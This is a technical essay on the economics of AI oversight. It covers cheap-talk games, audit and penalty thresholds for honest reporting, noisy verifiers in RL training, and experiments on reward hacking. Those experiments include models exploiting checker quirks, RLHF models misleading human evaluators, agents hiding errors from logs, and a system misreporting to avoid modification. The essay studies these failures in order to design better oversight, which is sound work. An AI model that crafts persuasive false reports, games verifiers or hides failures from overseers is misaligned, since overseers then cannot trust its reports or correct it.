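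Two discouraging results about lie detection also don't apply to AI oversight. Better detection could do harm in Balbuzanov's model because the receiver could punish a lie only by choosing a different action, which some senders wanted. An overseer can instead impose a fixed loss of reward, which no sender wants, so catching more lies always makes lying less attractive if the false positive rate stays the same. In Sadakane and Tam's model, inspection was worthwhile only if some lying remained, but an overseer can program audits to continue even if every report is honest.

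The overseer has an unusually strong position in training. Calvano and colleagues assume that the receiver is one of many users of the same algorithm and so cannot influence what it learns. They conjecture, but have not tested, that a patient receiver who could influence the algorithm would eventually get the messages he wanted by penalising the others. An overseer who sets the rewards is much closer to that patient receiver than to an ordinary user.

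A fixed rule has drawbacks, however. It penalises an honest admission when the monitor flags it by mistake, even if the overseer would have forgiven it after a closer look. It also keeps rewarding exaggeration until somebody rewrites the rule, whereas a receiver in equilibrium discounts exaggeration. The commitment to a rule usually covers only training. A developer who later reads an agent's report still decides freely whether to merge the code, so the classic model of the receiver often fits that case better.

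### Reports with a literal meaning

If every sender in a cheap-talk game adds 0.1 to the true state and the receiver knows this, the receiver can subtract 0.1 and learn the state exactly. Economists would call this communication fully informative, and no one is misled. By contrast, a coding agent's statement that all tests passed already has a meaning in English, so it is false if a test failed, even if experienced developers have learned to discount such claims.

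An overseer can therefore ask whether a single report is honest without working out an equilibrium. The classic measures of information still apply because they show how much a well-informed reader could learn, but a high score no longer implies honesty.

Training may help keep messages close to their ordinary meaning. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, the sender settled on a natural vocabulary when it was penalized slightly for departing from it, or when some receivers took every message at face value. However, such receivers also give the sender an incentive to exaggerate.

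### Trained senders and shared policies

Crawford and Sobel treat the sender's bias as fixed. AISI's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* notes that in AI training, the sender's preferences can change in response to its earlier actions. The classic finding that a smaller conflict of interest allows more communication remains useful, but the overseer can now try to reduce the conflict. However, a system that is aware of being trained may want to avoid modification, and so may have a reason to misreport that is unrelated to the task and missing from the classic payoffs.

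Training also adds noise, because a learning sender has to try messages at random to learn how well each is rewarded. These trials act like the transmission errors in the eleven-state example, so even an unbiased sender learns to exaggerate. In Calvano and colleagues' main simulations with an unbiased sender, none of the runs ended in full honesty, including those that started there, but every run kept at least 98% of the benefit of full honesty. Phasing out the experimentation very slowly nearly always led to full honesty.

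A deployed model typically runs as many copies with the same parameters. If the model learned a weakness in a monitor during training, every copy has learned it, so the monitor's misses will be correlated. But an overseer can also give the same case to hundreds of copies and measure how often they misreport it, while the receiver in the classic games gets one message from one sender.

Ederer and Min's seller commits to a reporting rule and lies more as detection improves. The seller chooses the rule as a whole, taking into account how lies about bad products affect trust in claims about good ones. An AI system with a fixed policy does not necessarily have this kind of commitment, because its policy may not have been chosen as a whole. Calvano and colleagues' learner, for example, adjusts its messages in each state separately and ignores how lies in one state affect trust in another. Ederer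 and Min's warning would be more relevant if a developer compared whole models by their total sales and kept the most persuasive one.

### Language models as biased advisers

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models behave in Crawford and Sobel's game. The researchers told each model the state, its bias and the payoff rule, and asked for a single message. They first tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. They later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. The study collected 39,569 messages in all. Some of the main prompts were neutral, some told the model to maximise its payoff, and some stressed honesty.

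A statistical program played the receiver by learning from the messages how to predict the state. The table gives the share of uncertainty about the state that the messages removed, where 1 means the messages identified the state to within a twentieth of the range. The averages leave out Llama, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its calls.

| Bias b | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Uncertainty removed in that equilibrium | Uncertainty removed by the models |
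|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The models became less informative as their bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they revealed far more than any equilibrium allows. They stated the exact state when they had no bias and typically added the bias to the state when they had one. For example, a model that saw 0.5 and had a bias of 0.12 would say "0.62". At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of the state plus the bias, so at most 0.5% could have been the exact state. The models revealed almost the same amount under the honesty prompt as under the payoff prompt. Without a hint, none of the reasoning models adopted the vague intervals that the theory predicts.

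It is less clear whether "0.62" is a lie. The prompt didn't require the message to describe the state, so the number could be a recommended action. A reader who knows about the offset subtracts it and loses nothing, while the sender loses 0.0144. If the reader takes the number at face value, the reader loses 0.0144 and the sender gets exactly what it wanted.

When the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models did so in at most 0.5% of theirs. The reasoning models may not have worked out the intervals themselves, since the formula is standard and probably appears in their training data. When the researchers gave the models an impossible number of intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash returned to the correct ones with any frequency, in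 9% to 35% of its messages.

Vagueness would also have been a bad choice. With a bias of 0.12 and a receiver who has already learned how to read the sender, the sender loses 0.0144 by revealing everything and 0.0496 by using the equilibrium intervals. So the experiment doesn't show what these models would do if being vague gave them a better result.

The receiver program also misread some messages because of how they were worded. It took the first number in each message as the value, so it read "Interval 7" as 7. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval solution in 80% of its messages, yet the program classed it as a sender that distinguished only two intervals. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found this error, which no test in their original analysis would have revealed, by checking the text of the messages directly.

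### Agents that talk before they act

Cheap talk between AI agents can change behaviour for reasons that the classic theory doesn't cover. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small language models play four two-action games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, for ten rounds. The models were Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They ran 19,200 pairs, and in half of them each agent sent the other a non-binding one-sentence message before every round.

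Agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages reduced switching by a statistically significant amount in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and significantly increased it in five. With messages, agents also chose the cooperative action more often and earned more.

Much of the effect came from two models that behaved strangely without messages. Qwen and Granite changed their action in more than 90% of transitions, even in a game called Harmony, where the cooperative action is better whatever the other player does. Most Qwen pairs in that game switched together, so both players alternated between earning 5 points and earning nothing, when they could have earned 5 every round. Lorè and colleagues measured whether actions persisted, which is weak evidence of whether the messages were honest. But their results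 do show that a message can steady a model's behaviour without changing its incentives, and that small models may miss even an obvious best action.

### The dispute over equilibrium models

Critics of applying game theory here can argue from both experiments that trained models do not play equilibrium strategies, since the advisers revealed too much and the silent agents alternated for no good reason. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), a benchmark of strategic reasoning, no model randomised its actions in the proportions that equilibrium requires. Ederer and Min's seller, who has to lie about a precise share of bad products, is therefore a doubtful guide to what a language model will do.

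Learning theory also supports the critics. Calvano and colleagues prove that any policy their learning sender settles on must be close to an equilibrium, but also that the sender never settles on a policy unless the bias is very small. In simulations with 21 states and a bias of 0.1 or 0.2, senders in the higher states shared messages, while those in lower states kept switching to messages used in the states above them. Once a message had lost its old meaning, senders nearer the middle started using it, and the cycle continued. The receiver kept up with these changes, and both players did better than in the best equilibrium.

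Training can still converge to equilibrium under other conditions. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) let a sender and a receiver learn together in a game with six states, and ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias. Most runs ended in an equilibrium. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, it was the most informative one or the next best. In their setup, random experimentation fades and the receiver learns gradually, while Calvano and colleagues keep some experimentation and use a receiver that responds perfectly at once. These differences may explain the opposite results. When low states were more likely than high ones, however, the receiver sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the messages, despite convergence. Condorelli and Furlan had no convincing explanation for this.

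More capable models may also come closer to the theory. In the games with known solutions, one model in *GENSTRAT* almost always chose an equilibrium action, although it did not randomise correctly. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) finds that GPT-5's estimates of what games are worth to the players were closer to the game-theoretic values than those of its predecessor, o3, and further from human judgements. However, a model that estimates payoffs accurately may not play well.

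The dispute matters less than it seems for much of AI oversight. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that a learner faces an ordinary optimisation problem if the other players' behaviour is fixed, but not once they are learning too. An overseer who fixes the monitor and the reward rule for a training run gives the AI an ordinary optimisation problem, so it is enough to work out which report earns more reward on average, without finding an equilibrium. Simple learning algorithms are then guaranteed to find the best policy if they explore enough, although large neural networks have no such guarantee.

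The interaction becomes a game again when the overseer retrains the monitor in response to what the system has learned. Calvano and colleagues' encouraging results depend on a receiver who adapts faster than the sender. The researchers conjecture that a slower receiver would get less information, because the sender would keep adjusting to outdated responses, and that communication might even collapse. An overseer who updates a monitor every few months while the AI system trains continuously would be a slower receiver.

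## When random errors leave honesty the best policy

When the monitor and the reward rule are fixed, simple arithmetic shows which report earns more reward on average and how much random error there can be before honest reporting stops being the best policy.

### The basic condition

Suppose the overseer picks reports to check at random, each with audit probability q. An honest report then draws a flag with probability q × FPR, and a flag costs D, so honest reporting earns an average of

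−q × FPR × D.

A false report starts G ahead but draws a flag with probability q × TPR, for an average of

G − q × TPR × D.

Honesty is the better policy if the first average is higher than the second. Moving the penalties to one side gives q × (TPR − FPR) × D > G, or

q × J × D > G.

The left side is the expected penalty for a false report minus the expected penalty for an honest one due to false alarms. For the coding agent, J = 0.7, D = 5 and G = 1, so q must exceed 1/3.5, or about 0.29.

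| Audit probability q | Average reward for admitting the failure | Average reward for claiming success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| 0.29 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −3.00 |

Honesty is still the best policy even if the overseer leaves about 70% of reports unchecked and uses a monitor that misses a fifth of lies. Doubling D to 10 would halve the required audit probability.

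The agent has to learn from scored attempts which report earns more, though, and just above the threshold the difference is small. At q = 0.3, honesty earns only 0.05 more on average, while a single flag changes a reward by 5. The agent would have to try each report about 8,500 times before the difference was twice the typical chance error in the comparison. If the overseer checks every report, the difference is 2.5 and a handful of attempts is enough.

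Recent work on AI agents derives similar conditions, usually without accounting for false alarms. *Truthful and Trustworthy IoT AI Agents via Immediate-Penalty Enforcement* (2025) proves that truthful reporting is stable among agents trading in an auction if the penalty exceeds the largest possible gain from misreporting divided by the chance of detection. This is the condition above with an FPR of zero. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) also accounts for the effort of writing each report. A lie that takes more effort to write should need less detection to deter, but the paper's inequality has the opposite sign, which doesn't follow from its payoff formulas.

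Ignoring false alarms makes audits look more effective than they are. Without false alarms, the coding agent's threshold would be only slightly lower, at 0.25 instead of 0.29. But if the monitor flagged half of all honest reports, J would be 0.3 and the true threshold would be 0.67.

### Why false alarms matter as much as missed lies

If the monitor's true positive rate drops from 0.8 to 0.7, J falls to 0.6 and the audit threshold rises to 0.33. Raising its false positive rate from 0.1 to 0.2 instead has the same effect, because a false alarm makes honesty less attractive by the same amount that a missed lie makes lying more attractive.

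Economists have reached this conclusion about courts. *In dubio pro reo* (Nicita and Rizzolli, 2014) credits Png (1986) with arguing that wrongful acquittals raise the payoff from breaking the law, while wrongful convictions lower the payoff from obeying it. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) share the common view that convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty, but concede that deterrence theory supports it less clearly.

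Wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals weaken deterrence equally for anyone who cares only about average outcomes. A risk-averse person minds a fine more without the proceeds of an offence to offset it, so wrongful convictions weaken deterrence more than wrongful acquittals do. Training based on average reward involves no risk aversion, so the simple theory fits it better than it fits people.

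An overseer can also choose which reports to check. In the database example, if the overseer checked only claims of success, agents that admit failure would face no false alarms, and the threshold would fall to 0.25. The false alarms would then affect agents whose repairs had worked. At q = 0.3, those agents would lose 0.15 on average, but they would still report success because they gain one unit by doing so. This works only if no agent has a reason to falsely claim failure.

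### As J approaches zero

A weaker monitor needs more audits or larger penalties. With G = 1, the required values rise as follows.

| J | q must exceed (with D = 5) | D must exceed (if every report is checked) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | Impossible | 5 |
| 0.1 | Impossible | 10 |
| 0 | Impossible | Impossible |

Large penalties hurt honest agents when the overseer raises false alarms. At the threshold, an agent that always tells the truth loses an average of FPR × G / J to these errors, regardless of how the overseer balances q and D. The loss is only 0.14 for the coding agent, but for a monitor with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.5 it is 5, which is five times the gain from lying. An agent that could avoid reporting altogether might learn to do so.

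At J = 0, the monitor flags honest and false reports equally often, so the penalties cancel out and the false report keeps its advantage of G whatever the size of D. When J is negative, penalties increase that advantage. If the monitor flags 40% of false reports and 50% of honest ones, and the overseer checks everything, the false report is ahead by 1.5 with a penalty of 5 and by 2 with a penalty of 10. An overseer who knew this could reverse the monitor's verdicts and get a J of 0.1, but one who didn't know would probably respond to the lying by raising the penalty.

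### Training with automatic verifiers

The best evidence on this arithmetic comes from training on mathematics and programming, where a program called a verifier checks each answer and its verdict is the whole reward. These studies reward right answers rather than honest reports, and a wrong answer's only advantage is the chance that the verifier mistakenly accepts it. So G is zero, and the condition reduces to J > 0.

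As before, "positive" means an accepted answer. The verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a right one with probability ρ⁻, so J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

In *Rate or Fate*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how random errors affect GRPO, a common training method. GRPO is one of the methods that score a group of attempts and subtract the group's average from each score. It also divides each result by the group's standard deviation.

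Let p be the chance that the model gets a task wrong. The verifier then accepts a share a = (1 − ρ⁻) − Jp of all attempts, and the standard deviation of the reward is σ = √(a(1 − a)). After the division by σ, right answers score J/σ more than wrong ones on average. Rad and colleagues show that p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the size of the training steps. Every factor apart from J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Above zero, wrong answers die out. At zero, nothing pushes the model either way, and below zero wrong answers take over. The last factor makes progress slow when the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. A model that never finds a right answer gives training nothing to reinforce.

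Rad and colleagues summarise the effect of noise as "rate, not fate". They argue that as long as J is positive, a noisy verifier leads to the same end point as a perfect one but takes longer, so a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. This is a fair approximation early on, but their equation implies a longer delay near the end. With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, J is 0.7. Going from 50% wrong answers to 10% then takes about 1.7 times as long as with a perfect verifier, and going from 10% to 1% takes about 3.9 times as long. When nearly every answer is right, a rare mistake is easy to identify if the verifier never rejects right answers, but hard to distinguish from them if it rejects a fifth of them.

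To test the theory, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python tasks and measured its performance on 594 others. The model made eight attempts at each task. Software tests judged the attempts, and the researchers flipped some of the verdicts at random. They trained for 1,410 steps and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the tasks on its first attempt.

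| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Tasks solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change at J = 0 is clear, but it may look sharper than it should because the training software gave no reward to answers over the length limit. A deteriorating model may produce more of these answers, and rejecting the correct ones would lower J further.

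The two runs at J = 0.3 suggest that accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting right ones. Rad and colleagues cite their formula for the final stage of training in support, but it implies the opposite, since it is wrongful rejections that slow the final stage. Their main equation explains the result better when applied to the start of training, when the model fails about 87% of the time. If the verifier rejects 70% of right answers, few attempts earn a reward, so σ is small, and dividing by it magnifies the difference between right and wrong answers. The equation therefore predicts that the model initially learns more than twice as fast as it would if the verifier accepted 70% of wrong answers. In practice, about three-quarters of the groups of eight would contain no reward and the model would learn nothing from them, which may be why the measured gap was only 1.4 points.

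### Does noise only slow learning?

None of the noisy runs caught up with the clean one in the time available, and Rad and colleagues take no position on where they would have ended. More training wouldn't always help, because many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Rad and colleagues left this penalty out of their experiments, but their theory shows that training with it settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A lower J weakens the reward's effect, so the final model makes more mistakes however long training lasts.

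Other experiments support a milder version of the claim. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums with decimals and found that moderate random noise delayed learning but had little effect on final performance. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a standard set of mathematics problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. When they flipped 50%, which makes J zero, the model failed to learn.

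But in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers flipped 30% of rewards, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that value. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They had left out a common safeguard that limits the size of each update, and restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

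How errors are grouped also matters. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models to write code and compared flipping single attempts with flipping whole groups of attempts. According to *Checking the Checkers*, group-level flips of up to 15% kept the best result within 2 points of clean training, while flipping 10% of individual attempts lowered results by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A single value of J doesn't capture this difference.

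The threshold at J = 0 also has an exception. Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B completely random rewards, and its score on the same mathematics set rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. The limit on update sizes may amplify habits the model already had, such as reasoning in code. Another possibility is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a rising score on an old benchmark is poor evidence that a verifier carries information.

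### Correcting the reward

An overseer who knows the error rates can undo their effect on the average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* gives two ways to do it. The first, called backward correction, replaces the observed reward of 1 or 0 with

corrected reward = (observed reward − ρ⁺) / J.

With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, an accepted answer gets 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, or −0.14.

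| | Chance of 1.29 | Chance of −0.14 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

These are the averages that a perfect verifier would give, so the correction is unbiased. In general, the observed reward averages 1 − ρ⁻ = ρ⁺ + J for right answers and ρ⁺ for wrong ones. Subtracting ρ⁺ leaves J and 0, and dividing by J gives 1 and 0.

The same correction works for the coding agent's penalties. The penalty for each flag would be D/J, or 7.14 instead of 5, and each checked report would get back 0.71 whatever the verdict. On average, honest reports would then lose nothing and false ones would lose exactly 5, so the audit threshold would fall from 0.29 to 0.20. The improvement comes entirely from the larger penalty, since the monitor is no more accurate than before. Returning the 0.71 compensates honest agents for false alarms.

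Dividing by J also magnifies the randomness in each reward. At J = 0.7 the two possible rewards are 1.43 apart, and at J = 0.1 they are 10 apart. If the overseer overestimates the error rates, the divisor shrinks and training becomes less stable.

The second method, forward correction, avoids the division and needs only ρ⁻. Each answer gets a weight that determines how strongly training makes it more or less likely. An accepted answer gets ρ⁻ and a rejected one gets ρ⁻ − 1, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. Right answers then have an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and wrong answers have an average weight of 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, or −J. On average, training has no direct effect on right answers, but it makes wrong ones less likely, which makes right ones more likely because the probabilities sum to one. The average update points in the same direction as with a perfect verifier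 but is only J times as large.

Neither method has any effect if GRPO normalizes the rewards in the usual way. Subtracting the group's average removes any constant shift, and dividing by its standard deviation removes any change of scale, so the corrected rewards produce the same update as the uncorrected ones. The researchers therefore use a fixed or slowly changing scale instead of the group's standard deviation. Egashira and colleagues regard the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. If so, it can restore lost training speed but can't fix a bad verifier.

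An appeals procedure estimates ρ⁻ during training. A rule-based program that takes little compute checks all the answers first, and a small language model called TinyV rechecks a random sample of the rejections. Suppose the program accepts 40 answers out of 100 and rejects 60, and TinyV rechecks six of those and overturns one. That implies about ten wrongful rejections among the 60. If all 40 accepted answers were right, the program rejected about 10 of 50 right answers, so ρ⁻ is about 0.2. The estimate assumes that the program almost never accepts a wrong answer and that TinyV's verdicts are correct.

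The researchers trained four models and averaged their scores over six sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Rule-based program only | Language model as judge | Appeals used to fix rewards | Appeals with forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
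| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Forward correction raised scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based program alone. Rewarding the answers that TinyV rescued lowered the score for three of the four models, so the appeals were more useful for estimating an error rate than for changing individual verdicts. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had eight tries at each problem, the gain from forward correction disappeared (42.4% compared with 42.6%).

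Correction gave much larger gains in a stress test. The researchers made the verifier accept 20% of wrong answers and reject either 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on the format. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 20.3% to 17.6%, even though J was at least 0.35 for every format. Backward correction reached 31.2% and forward correction 31.9%. The corrected runs also dropped GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, which may account for some of the improvement.

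### Where errors depended on the answer

All of these formulas assume that the chance of an error in the overseer's signal depends only on whether the answer is right. *Checking the Checkers*, which covers 58 studies up to September 2026, collects many cases where this assumption was false.

Rule-based programs tend to reject right answers for recognisable reasons. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and the usual causes of these errors were language, formatting and notation. One program accepted any answer that was off by one if the reference answer was 10,000 or more. Errors also cluster by question. Across eight attempts at the same question, verdict errors had a correlation of 0.53, although part of this may reflect how hard the question was. Language models used as verifiers can approve an answer consisting only of a colon, and a model in training can learn to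 exploit such errors.

The rates also change with the model being checked and the difficulty of the questions. One verifier that worked without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. It wrongly rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of questions, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Zhou and colleagues measured these rates outside training, but if the rates also shift as a model improves during training, a J measured at the start will be out of date by the end.

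Zhu and Kang found a case where forward correction didn't help, even with the true error rates. They replaced reference answers with the model's own mistakes, so that on those questions the verifier rejected the right answer and rewarded a mistake the model already tended to make. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 when all of them were. Forward correction adjusts for the average error over all questions, but on the affected questions J is close to −1, so wrong answers are rewarded and right ones are not. Lv and colleagues' random flips also reversed the reward on whole questions, but they rewarded every wrong answer there instead of the one the model tended to give, which may be why they did so little damage. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, only rechecking the reference answers worked.

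## Errors that the AI system can learn to predict

The condition q × J × D > G uses a single true positive rate for all false reports. But an AI system can usually choose how to word a false report and what evidence to cite, and a monitor may catch some versions much more often than others. Training favours whichever version receives the most reward, so the overseer has to deter the false report that the monitor is worst at catching.

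### A persuasive false claim

Suppose the coding agent can claim success in two ways. The monitor flags a bare "all tests pass" with probability 0.8. If the agent adds a plausible account of the repair and quotes only the encouraging lines of the log, the probability drops to 0.3. The monitor flags honest admissions with probability 0.1, so J is 0.7 for the bare claim and 0.2 for the persuasive one.

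| Report | Chance of a flag if checked | Average reward at q = 0.5 | Average reward at q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the failure | 0.1 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| Bare claim of success | 0.8 | −1.00 | −3.00 |
| Persuasive claim of success | 0.3 | 0.25 | −0.50 |

Even if the overseer checks every report, the persuasive claim earns the same as an honest admission, because 1 × 0.2 × 5 equals the gain of 1. The persuasive claim earns more at any lower audit probability.

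For honesty to be the best policy, the condition must hold for every false report r that the system could produce:

q × (TPR(r) − FPR) × D > G.

As before, a larger penalty can make up for a J that is low but positive. If J is zero or less for even one false claim, no penalty is large enough and the condition fails.

An average true positive rate can hide this problem. If one false claim in twenty is persuasive before training, the overseer measures a TPR of 0.775 and calculates that checking 30% of reports is enough. Even if it checks half of them, persuasive claims earn 0.5 more than admissions, so training makes them more common, and the TPR falls towards 0.3 although nobody has changed the monitor.

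The error rate also depends on how hard the system searches for a weak spot. *Checking the Checkers* describes an attack on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks with automatic tests. With one attempt, the attacking program found an incorrect repair that passed the tests on 18.4% of the sampled tasks. This rose to 28.5% when it could keep trying.

### How training finds a weak spot

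Egashira and colleagues planted predictable errors in a checker for sums with decimals. In one version, the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", and in another, it accepted any answer that contained "python". Training with a correct checker brought accuracy to 85.6%. Accuracy stalled at 64.3% with the "Certainly" version and fell to 0.6% with the "python" version.

The two words had different effects because each came with its own style of answer. Models trained with "Certainly" put the word before ordinary, mostly correct working. Models trained with "python" wrote something resembling a program and gave an arbitrary number as its output, so rewarding that style taught them to stop doing the arithmetic.

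The checker's initial error rate didn't predict how much it harmed training. In another version, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, and by about step 50 it was accepting nearly all of the model's wrong answers. The researchers then halved the range of accepted errors, so that only wrong answers on one side of the correct value passed. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse final results, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

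Predictable rejections of correct answers did much less harm. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. Missed lies and false alarms weaken honesty equally when they are random. When they are predictable, a system can learn to avoid false alarms by rewording its honest reports, but it also has a reason to tell more of the lies it has learned the overseer will miss.

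Using a correct checker at every tenth step mostly prevented accuracy from stalling, but preventing a collapse took one at every second step. Even then, most models kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct working.

Models also find errors that nobody planted. In one experiment covered by *Checking the Checkers*, a language model acting as judge tended to approve answers that opened like a piece of reasoning. After training, 94.26% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

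Human judges have weaknesses too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward modeled on human ratings. The models chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for their choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

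Evaluators approved more of the models' answers after RLHF, but the models were hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. Each question had only two options, so the wrong answer was the same both times and only the argument for it changed. The trained models cherry-picked or invented evidence and argued more consistently for false conclusions.

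A similar change occurred in programming, where evaluators had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Because people wrote only two or three simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write programs that were harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests despite being wrong. The share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

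The study shows that a standard training method can make a human monitor less accurate without anyone intending it. It measured whether answers were correct, so it doesn't show that the models believed something other than what they argued. The models also had only about seven billion parameters, and evaluators with more time would probably have caught more errors.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

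Evaluators make predictable errors when they can't see everything the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem formally. In one example, an agent installs software while a human evaluator reads the log. The agent can add a short instruction that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package called CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error.

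Some illustrative numbers show when hiding errors pays. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. Installing with normal logging is then worth 0.5 on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth 0. An evaluator who sees nothing about CUDA in the log thinks there is a probability h that the agent hid a failure, and so values the result at −6h. The average score for hiding errors is

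½ × 6 + ½ × (−6h) = 3 − 3h,

which is higher than 0.5 whenever h is below 5/6. Unless the evaluator is at least 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure, training teaches the agent to hide errors. In small simulations, Lang and colleagues found that the agent's behaviour changed at the level of suspicion that their theory predicted.

An evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaved would not be fooled. If they knew that the agent always attempts the installation and hides any errors, they could infer from hearing nothing about the installation that it had failed. The receiver in the carrier-pigeon game could reason this way because he knew the sender's plan, but people who rate an AI system's work usually don't know its policy.

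Lang and colleagues prove a more general result. Let V be the average true value of a policy's results, and V_obs the average value that evaluators assign to them. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which evaluators overestimate the results, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Then

V_obs − V = E⁺ − E⁻.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), which builds on this work, calls the left side the evaluation error.

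Standard RLHF, carried out perfectly, finds the policy with the highest V_obs. Suppose this policy does not have the highest V, and the policy with the highest V does not have the highest V_obs. Then the trained policy has a higher V_obs and a lower V than the truly best policy, so its V_obs − V is larger. Since V_obs − V = E⁺ − E⁻, the trained policy must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both.

When E⁺ rises, the agent looks better partly because evaluators overrate it more, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. When E⁻ falls, evaluators underrate the agent less, but the real work suffers. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps. In their software example, an evaluator suspects that an agent with a short log skipped part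 of the job, so the agent learns to produce a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. Greater suspicion therefore reduces deceptive inflation but can cause overjustification.

The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log and that evaluators give consistent feedback based on what they believe happened. It applies to policies that are optimal for the training reward, and not every training run will produce such a policy.

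### Correcting for what evaluators believe

If developers know what an evaluator believes after reading each log, they can try to work out what the feedback implies about the events themselves. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard training did not find the best policy in any of them. Training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

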